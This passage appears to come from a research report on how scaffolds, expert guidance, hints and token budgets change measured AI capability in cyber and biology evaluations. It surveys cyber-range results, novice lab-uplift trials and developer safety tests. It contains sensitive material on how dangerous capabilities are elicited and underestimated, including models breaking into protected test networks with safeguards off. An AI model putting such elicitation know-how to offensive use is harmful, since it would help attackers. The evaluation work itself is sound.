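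Evaluators have responded with harder tests. In its 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives results on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a benchmark that the testing company Irregular released in June 2026. The benchmark covers several stages of an attack, including gaining access to a restricted network.

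The UK AI Security Institute still uses a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens to estimate the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, even though it says both artificially lower success rates. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate an estimate. The restrictions also let it compare successive models.

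## Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

Experts' procedures and tools raised the scores of models released between 2024 and 2026, sometimes by a lot. Newer models may not need that help. If so, the choice of scaffold will matter less each year, and tests with a plain set-up will become more accurate. On general software tasks, the gap seems to have narrowed since late 2024. Researchers have much less evidence about specialist help. In cybersecurity, a small token budget can now lower a model's score as much as a poor scaffold can.

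### Measuring a change in the gap

To find out whether a gap has shrunk, evaluators need four scores, all from the same tasks and with the same budget:

change in gap = (new model with better scaffold − new model with baseline scaffold) − (old model with better scaffold − old model with baseline scaffold)

Even with all four, a falling gap is hard to interpret, because no score can rise above 100%. Suppose a better scaffold raises an old model's success rate from 30% to 60%, which multiplies its odds of success by 3.5. A newer model scores 80% with the baseline scaffold. If the better scaffold also multiplies the newer model's odds by 3.5, its score rises to 93%. The gap falls from 30 points to 13, even though the scaffold improves both models' odds by the same factor.

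Weak models can have small gaps too, because they cannot use the help. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained only about 4 points from the SkillsBench procedures. On a fixed set of tasks, the gap will therefore tend to widen as models learn to use a scaffold and close once they no longer need it. It may open again when evaluators switch to harder tasks.

Researchers can also express the gap in training compute. By the 2023 estimate, techniques applied after training improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Epoch AI research cited by the AI Security Institute found that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the techniques were equivalent to roughly one to two years of growth. But the estimate covers more than scaffolds, and it predates the late-2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step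 by step before they answer.

### General-purpose scaffolds on software tasks

The AI Security Institute has tracked the gap over time on SWE-bench, a public benchmark in which models fix real problems reported in software projects. The institute compares the strongest model in a simple scaffold with the best agent outside developers had built by the same date. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the institute says scaffolding gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". It is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. A starting score of 40% would rise to about 80% in the first case and about 56% in the second.

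A 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, which Starace cites, gives a clearer figure for a single model of that period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in one version of SWE-bench with light elicitation and 62.2% with more thorough elicitation, a gap of 29 points.

These gains were large compared with the progress from one model to the next. According to the institute, even the newest model in a simple scaffold had historically performed worse than the best agent built on the previous generation. A developer who tested a new model only in a simple scaffold could therefore have recorded a lower score than outsiders were already getting with an older model.

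By late 2025, the gap on the institute's chart showed signs of narrowing. Reasoning models may partly explain this, because they can break down a problem and keep track of their progress, which scaffolds used to do for them. The institute also gives two reasons why the narrowing may not be real. SWE-bench may have become too easy to separate the best agents. Outside developers need time to adapt their scaffolds to a new model, whereas a simple scaffold works with it immediately.

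In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial scaffolds do better than its own. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Many people expected METR's estimates to be too low because it uses two general scaffolds, while Anthropic and OpenAI have put much work into their programming agents, Claude Code and Codex. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and compared the results with those from its own scaffolds.

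The time horizons measured with Claude Code and Codex showed no statistically significant difference from those measured with METR's own scaffolds. METR recalculated the time horizons many times from random resamples of its data, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5%.

METR checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens by raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the estimate barely changed. The run logs show other possible reasons. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered to do more work when there was no user to reply, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept to its plan after the plan had stopped making sense. Companies design these products for programmers who check in on the agent, but nobody did so during METR's tasks. METR thought small changes to the products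 might make them moderately better at its tasks.

METR had never found a large gap, so this result does not show that the gap has shrunk. In its experiments with GPT-4, the most elaborate scaffold added only 8 points, which was within the margin of error. Its less formal tests of the commercial products, which began in April 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, showed no major improvement either. The institute's SWE-bench series probably shows a larger gap because it uses the best scaffold available for that benchmark at each date. Developers compete on SWE-bench and can tune their agents to it, but nobody had tuned Claude Code or Codex to METR's tasks.

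*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, found similarly small differences in success but large ones in token use. It tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming and command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates in any two scaffolds differed by no more than 8 percentage points, and only the largest of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40 between combinations of model and scaffold. Each scaffold also had a typical way of failing that was the same with both models. For example, one tended to leave the agent idling until time ran out.

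These scaffolds would score almost equally under a high token limit, but under a low one the less efficient scaffold would run out of tokens before finishing tasks that the more efficient one could complete, and so would score lower. Part of the apparent convergence may therefore depend on how many tokens evaluators allow.

### Gaps that have not closed

Starace's comparison on GAIA, the set of everyday assistant tasks, was designed to test whether better models depend less on their scaffold. Before collecting the data, Starace registered a prediction that they would. Each of five models ran in three scaffolds: a simple loop, a version with separate planning and reviewing roles, and a version that wrote a full plan before starting work. The gap for each model is the difference between its best and worst scaffold, leaving out runs spoiled by a software fault:

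| Model | Gap on easier tasks | Gap on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

The first three models belong to one family and appear in order of capability. As the models got stronger, the gap fell steadily on the easier tasks, as Starace had predicted, but did not fall on the harder ones. This is roughly what we would expect if a scaffold stops helping once a task is easy for the model. Opus 4.7 already solved more than 80% of the easier tasks with the simple loop.

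Other features of the experiment weaken the finding on harder tasks. If the spoiled runs count as failures, the gaps on those tasks become 20, 10 and 14 points, and Opus no longer has the largest. The difference in web tools also matters. Starace's statistical model estimates nearly the same benefit for Opus from both of the more structured scaffolds, so most of its gap is between those two and the simple loop, which used a different web tool.

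Starace also left reasoning off for all five models to limit the cost. A model that cannot reason at length before acting probably benefits more from a scaffold that makes it plan. The gaps might be smaller with reasoning on, which is how most users would run the models.

A much larger gap appeared in September 2026 in results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold that the organisers use for every provider and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. This 37-point difference is evidence that scaffolds still matter, even for one of the strongest models available. The two scores alone are not enough to determine whether OpenAI's scaffold gave the model better memory, more attempts or information about the puzzles, and only information about the puzzles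 would count as expert knowledge.

The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. It can be small for models that are several months old and large for a newer one, so an evaluator cannot assume that the gap is small because a model is recent. The problem may be less serious when comparing models. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, which found that models kept roughly the same ranking even when a change of scaffold made their scores hard to predict.

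### Why convergence says little about specialist knowledge

A general-purpose scaffold helps a model plan, remember what it has done and recover from mistakes. These abilities are useful for almost every task, so developers have a strong commercial reason to train models in them. Once a model has learned them, the scaffold adds little. Developers have less reason to teach a model how an experienced virologist spots a failing experiment, because few customers need to know this, and experts may never have written such knowledge down where a model could learn it.

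When two scaffolds that lack the same specialist knowledge score equally, the result doesn't show how much that knowledge would help. The accountant from the beginning of this report could get the same mediocre audit from Claude Code and METR's simple loop, but her notes on which entries tend to hide mistakes might still improve either one.

SkillsBench supports this, since its agents were already running in general-purpose programs when they received the written procedures. Even GPT-5.5, which is newer than the GPT-5 that METR tested, gained almost 16 points from the procedures.

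Results from software also may not carry over to fields such as biology or industrial control systems. The long built-in prompts and editing tools in Claude Code and Codex reflect their developers' knowledge of programming. This specialist help added little in METR's tests, but that may only be because models are already very good at programming, which companies train them intensively to do. In the first version of SkillsBench, software engineering had the smallest gain of any field.

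The main evidence on whether models are outgrowing specialist tools comes from one follow-up to the Incalmo experiment. In January 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 working on nine simulated networks without the toolkit that earlier models had needed. The model made no meaningful progress on five of them. It succeeded in two of five attempts on another, the copy of the Equifax network.

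Earlier models had achieved almost nothing without the toolkit, so performance without it had clearly risen. But Sonnet 4.5's two successes in five attempts on the Equifax network without the toolkit are compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%, and on most of the networks the model still depended on expert-built tools. If it had succeeded every time on the Equifax network with the toolkit, the gap there would still have been 60 points.

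A summary that covered only the best network could say that Sonnet 4.5 "no longer needs the toolkit", but it would omit the five networks where the model still needed it. Specialist tools seem to become unnecessary one problem at a time, starting with problems for which the model already has the relevant knowledge.

### Token budgets

A model can also fail because the evaluators stopped it too early. They usually limit the number of tokens, the number of actions, or the cost of each attempt. Until recently, these limits made little difference in cyber tests, because older models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake, and mostly used extra tokens for more unproductive work.

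The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests by the institute and the testing company Irregular. The institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both older and newer models did better with the larger budgets, but the newer ones, released around November 2025, improved more. About 8% of the institute's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

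The institute's success rates followed a simple pattern, in which each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(number of tokens)

Here *a* is a starting level and *b* is the gain from one doubling. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add a little over 5 points. Gaining the next 5 points would require doubling the tokens to 100 million, and the 5 after that would require 200 million. The pattern must end eventually, since success rates cannot exceed 100%.

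An increase from 5% to 30% is as large as many of the gains from expert-written scaffolding, and an attacker can get it without expertise by paying for more tokens. At the institute's 50-million-token limit, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluators pay more in total because they have to repeat many tasks several times, so they may set a lower limit than an attacker with a single target would.

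Spending more can sometimes replace work on the scaffold too. Someone with only the old scaffold from the institute's two-week experiment could have matched the improved one's 25% success rate by spending about eight times as much. An attacker who can afford this can reach the same success rate without the improved scaffold. But in some cases no budget may be enough, possibly including Sonnet 4.5 on the five networks where it made no progress.

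Irregular proposes a measure that takes the cost of failed attempts into account:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

When the budget per attempt is very small, the cost per success is high because hardly any attempts succeed. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. A practical attacker would choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest. A better scaffold could change that budget, so evaluators need to find it separately for each scaffold.

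The benefit of a larger token budget depends partly on the scaffold. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the institute had to add a tool that condensed the history of each attempt to let the models use 50 million tokens. Without such a tool, the larger budget would have helped less. But models in the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used the extra tokens, so some of the effect comes from the model.

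The effect may also be weaker outside cybersecurity. When METR gave Claude Code four times the budget, its performance on software tasks showed almost no change, and the institute cites other METR results that also suggest this. Persistence may help more in cybersecurity because finding a way into a network often involves trying many possibilities, only one of which has to work. Neither organisation has tested that explanation.

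A fixed token budget also distorts comparisons over time. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The true rate of improvement may be faster, because the institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task and newer models gain the most from larger budgets. On its cyber ranges, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens and still expected that more would have helped.

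The same article illustrates how quickly the baseline has risen. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the institute's six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Because it never failed, no scaffold could have improved its score on these tasks.

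### The Zero Energy range

The institute responded by building harder cyber ranges. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in April 2026. Later that year, the institute spent five months building a much better protected network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, writes that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness, so a model had to find a way in that the designers did not know about.

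The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December with results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 74%, though it may be less than 100%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

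Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. In the Incalmo experiment, experts had to supply working tools because the models tested there could not reliably produce them. A model that can make the tools it needs during an attack has less use for a toolkit prepared in advance, at least against networks of this kind.

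Some conditions of the test favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the scores reflect what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A defender who noticed the intrusion could have cut off access at any point during a typical 15-hour run. Without the head start, the model might not have succeeded every time.

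The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the purpose of the range and the models tested, but doesn't describe the scaffold. The published scores compare models, so they don't measure the elicitation gap. This matters little for GPT-6.2 Astra, because it succeeded in every run and a better scaffold could only reduce the time and cost.

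GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it could not break into Zero Energy with the scaffold and budget it had. Sonnet 4 also failed on almost every network in the Incalmo experiment until it had the toolkit. Zero Energy is much harder than those networks, and a toolkit might not have been enough for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if specialists could have helped it break in, attackers with the same skills would have had this capability before the institute's scores showed it.

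## Biology: trials with novices and tests with expert information supplied

A model can carry out the whole task in a cyber test, but laboratory work needs a person. A biology trial therefore measures that person's skill along with the model's. Most published trials gave the models to novices, who may benefit much less from them than a specialist would.

### The Active Site trial

The largest trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

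For eight weeks, participants came to a laboratory for four-hour sessions and worked independently on five practical tasks. The tasks represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but none involved a dangerous virus, and participants did not have to link the stages together. The researchers told participants what each task should produce but not how to do it. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

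The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed them, as did five of the 76 in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher, so a large absolute gain is unlikely.

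The relative effect is much less certain. Hong and colleagues report it as a risk ratio, the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's. The success rates below follow from their published ratios and differences.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
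| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three central tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The interval in the last row is so wide that models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

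The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had tested only that outcome.

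Hong and colleagues also measured how far people got before they failed. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Another model, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

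Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably concludes that the models probably had no large effect but showed signs of helping modestly with individual tasks. The trial was less sensitive than planned. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

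### How the participants used the models

All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. It covered prompting and ways to catch made-up answers, but contained no examples from the study. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. About 40% of the group's participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

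People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting skill than participants had learned. People may also have turned to the models more when they were stuck, which would hide any benefit. Both groups most often named YouTube as a helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text.

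By the eighth week, the AI group thought the models were helping them less than they had in the second week, while the internet group had become more convinced that a model would have helped.

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that it measured the combined effect of a model's capability and the participants' ability to use it. The result may therefore underestimate what other people could do with the same models, particularly after outside developers have had months to build tools for them. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against using the result to estimate the worst case or the effect of models with extra scaffolding. The trial shows what a novice could do after a short general course, but not what the same novice could do with a specialist's instructions.

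### Locating the failures in the cloning task

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lack of manual skill explained why only a few people finished the cloning task. The team, from RAND and SecureBio, read the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. SecureBio has also published an essay against relying on the tacit-knowledge barrier.

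Participants first had to choose the right components from a set and a suitable method for combining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) made the correct products. On those figures, most people knew what to do but failed when they tried to do it.

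The notebooks told a different story. Many of the 56 had requested several components, of which the correct ones were only a part, and then used a wrong combination in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues reclassified each participant according to their final attempt:

| What happened in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used a wrong combination of components | 27 |
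| Used a right combination with a wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable combination and method but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |
| Total | 77 |

Only 29 people had a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The 21% figure counted 44 people as failing at the hands-on step, but 27 of them could not have succeeded in their final attempt however skilfully they worked.

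More people failed because they made a wrong choice than because they carried out a right one poorly, which weakens the argument that manual skill was the main barrier. Bad advice from the models was partly responsible. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had also noticed that they often recommended the wrong components. The reanalysis team reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to poorly written prompts. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, although better advice in a replayed conversation does not show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

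Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed the hands-on step. The true success rate may be lower than the observed 41%, for three reasons.

- The 29 may have been unusually able. People who questioned the model's advice, or wrote clearer prompts, may also have been more careful in the laboratory.
- The classification uses only the last attempt. Suppose someone made the right choice, failed at the bench, and then switched to a wrong combination. The table counts that person as making a wrong choice, which removes a hands-on failure from the calculation.
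- Twenty-nine is a small number. Even if they were typical, their results would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

We can put rough limits on the answer by supposing that the 31 people with an unworkable combination or method had been given a workable one. If all 31 had still failed, the success rate at the hands-on step would have been 12 out of 60, or 20%. If they had succeeded as often as the other 29, the rate would have been 41%, and about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task instead of 12.

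These counts cover only the AI group, so they do not explain why it did no better than the internet group. They suggest, however, that missing information held people back more than the original analysis implied. In Collins's terms, knowing which components to use is relational knowledge, which a specialist can write down, while a steady hand is somatic knowledge. Nobody tested whether a specialist's note would have let the 31 succeed.

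The reanalysis was possible only because the participants kept notebooks and the researchers saved their conversations. If the researchers had recorded only who finished, they would have left no basis for questioning the 21% figure.

### Novices who did worse than the model alone

The clearest evidence that novices use models badly comes from the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

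A commentary called *Novice Uplift?* puts the underlying accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them, so the novices improved a great deal but still got most answers wrong. The ratio of those two figures is about 3.4, and their odds ratio is about 3.9, so 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model rather than simple division.

Novices using models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The results for the multiple-choice and short written tasks also depended on only ten novices, who completed many tasks over two months. The other 47 novices typically did one long task each.

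The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. To test the models alone on the multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave them each question with a plain prompt and no examples. A novice who copied the question to the model and accepted its answer would often have scored higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants used poor strategies.

Some of the difference may come from participants' choice of model, which may have held them back as much as their prompts did. They could choose among many models, including weaker ones, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through the study.

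The questions also contained expertise, because specialists had chosen the right terms and the relevant facts when writing them. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why high scores on such questions did not carry over to their laboratory. A novice whose experiment has failed has to notice what matters and describe it herself before the model's knowledge can help her.

Tests by the AI Security Institute suggest the same thing. In mid-2024, a model first outperformed specialists on the institute's ordinary troubleshooting questions, which describe common problems with experiments. A separate set combines images with text that imitates how a novice would ask for advice. Until mid-2025, models' answers to these questions were far worse than advice from a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory. The delay may be partly due to the images rather than the novice wording.

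One part of Zhang and colleagues' study came close to testing expert information. For a set of long virology tasks, the researchers gave participants the published paper that described the system behind the task, which meant someone with expertise had already found the right source. Both groups received the paper, so the study doesn't show how much it helped. Zhang and colleagues think providing it probably reduced the measured benefit of AI, since a model might otherwise have found the paper for the novices.

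Safeguards did not make much difference to these participants. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted from the models.

### Written protocols and supplied identifiers

A protocol is a written plan for an experiment, and writing one requires no manual skill. The AI Security Institute's finding of 4.7 times higher odds comes from a task in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, using either leading models or the internet alone.

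This result is much stronger than Active Site's, but the two are compatible. The institute counted a plan as a success if it looked workable on paper, while Active Site required participants to produce the right result in the laboratory, where each further stage gave them another chance to fail. The institute's figure is best read as evidence about planning.

The institute also reports that novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for people without a model. The link between heavier use and success does not show that the model caused the success, because more determined people may both ask more questions and work harder. Active Site found no clear link between heavier use and success in cell culture.

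In another test, the institute varied the information it gave to the model itself. The model had to retrieve records from an online genetic database as part of a larger design. In the easier version, the testers supplied the records' identifiers. In the harder version, they described what they wanted in general terms, and the model had to work out which records it needed and how to find them. By late 2025, the best models retrieved every record correctly in the easier version and were still improving on the harder one.

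The testers had removed part of the task in the easier version, so the difference between the two scores is not quite an elicitation gap. Under METR's guidelines, failing for lack of such a hint counts as a real failure. The easier version's score is the relevant one for a specialist who already knows the identifiers, and the harder version's for a novice who has to rely on the model for them.

Expert information can remove one obstacle without enabling a model to finish the task. Even when given the identifiers, the models struggled to complete the design from beginning to end, sometimes because they put the parts together in the wrong order.

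### A one-sentence hint

More recent models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. The AI agent receives the records that existed when the laboratory had to decide, and must choose the next step. Graders use about 20 yes-or-no criteria to compare its answer with the laboratory's decision.

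The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. According to Reilly and colleagues, one-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the relevant knowledge.

If so, the agents failed because they did not identify which part of their knowledge applied. Naming the standard method similarly helped in the SkillsBench flood task. In both cases, the expert added very few words, and a test without them would have underestimated what the model could do for someone who knew what to point out.

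A hint can give away part of the answer as well as bring out an agent's knowledge. Its writer already knows what the laboratory decided, whereas a scientist giving advice in the middle of a real project doesn't. Other good next steps may also have existed, but the grading criteria gave no credit for them. Each agent attempted the 20 tasks only once, and the interval around GPT-6 Astra's score runs from 34% to 48%.

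### Anthropic's trials

AI developers run their own tests before releasing a model. Anthropic's usually involve people with more training than Active Site's participants, so they are better evidence of how much help a scientist could get from a model.

For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's report, gives the average number of critical failures in their protocols:

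| Model | Critical failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

No participant produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview, the newest model, did best, but Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5. Differences between the groups of participants may explain that result, and if so, they could also explain part of Mythos Preview's lead. The figures compare models and do not measure the value of better guidance.

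In September 2026, Anthropic described an exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in which five PhD-level biologists each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours. Their task was a defensive one, to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

The teams with plant-disease experts scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which kind of team wrote each plan. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists with a model can largely overcome their lack of specialist knowledge on this task, while specialists keep a small advantage because they notice technical details. For example, they saw that two parts of a plan conflicted, which the model had not mentioned.

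Five teams are too few to show that the two kinds are equal. Every team had a model and someone skilled in using it, so the exercise cannot show how much each contributed. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but no team tried to do so.

Another group in the same report had less success. Anthropic asked some of its own science fellows to design a harmful agent with the model's help, using instructions similar to those it gave outside experts. Reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible, with significant gaps. The fellows said the model helped them sort good ideas from bad ones, but that they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful information.

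Expert knowledge also mattered after the model had answered. The model tended to begin with an optimistic plan and revise it readily when someone objected, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who didn't know how to challenge it carried forward errors that more knowledgeable users were more likely to catch. A novice may therefore do badly with a model even if she asks a good question, because she cannot tell which parts of the answer to reject.

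The outside experts disagreed about how helpful the model was. They rated it from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The same model scored 0.58 on a written virology test on which experts had averaged 0.22. A model can therefore score far above experts on prepared questions even when experts find it moderately useful as an assistant.

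In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the most serious biological threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such attackers could hire scientists, so we can learn little about them from a trial with undergraduates.

### The missing comparison

The people who used the models in these studies had very different skills and support:

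| Study | Who questioned the model | Support for the user | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Four-hour general course | Internet alone |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | A choice of models; some had earlier prompting experience | Internet alone, and models alone |
| AI Security Institute, protocols | Non-experts | Not reported | Internet alone |
| Anthropic, crop disease | PhD-level biologists | A specialist in language models | Teams with different expertise |
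| Anthropic, science fellows | Scientifically trained staff | Instructions similar to the experts' | No control group |

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees with no laboratory experience used a reasoning model, and a comparison group had only the internet.

Measuring what expert-written scaffolding adds requires comparing two similar groups that use the same model, one with guidance prepared by an expert and one without. None of these trials reports that comparison, and it is missing for biology. The closest substitutes are the institute's test with supplied identifiers and the LabBench questions with hints. In both, the models worked without a human user.

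A full trial would need four groups, because good guidance might help people whether or not they have a model. Here is an invented example:

| | Without expert guidance | With expert guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 7% succeed | 25% succeed |
| AI and internet | 10% succeed | 40% succeed |

In this example, the guidance adds 18 percentage points without AI and 30 with it, so the benefit of having AI rises from 3 points to 15. Researchers who tested only people without the guidance would conclude that AI barely matters. If the guidance instead raised the internet group from 7% to 40%, matching the AI group, AI would add nothing once people had the guidance, even though many more of them would succeed.

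Such a trial would have to be large. If 6.6% of participants succeeded without AI, as in Active Site's internet group, researchers would need about 250 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. That is more than three times as many per group as Active Site had, and it assumes the same kind of one-sided test. Measuring whether guidance changes the effect of AI would take even more people. According to a co-author's post for METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and skilled staff are harder to find than funding.

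## Cyber: a trial with people and documented attacks

Cybersecurity research, like the biology trials, lacks a comparison between people with and without an expert's guidance. But it has another source of evidence, because AI developers have caught attackers who built their own scaffolds and used them against real organisations.

### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The tasks formed three attack chains, in which participants answered a series of questions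 that led towards a complete attack.

Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. Most of the effects on completing a whole chain were not statistically significant, whatever the participants' skill level.

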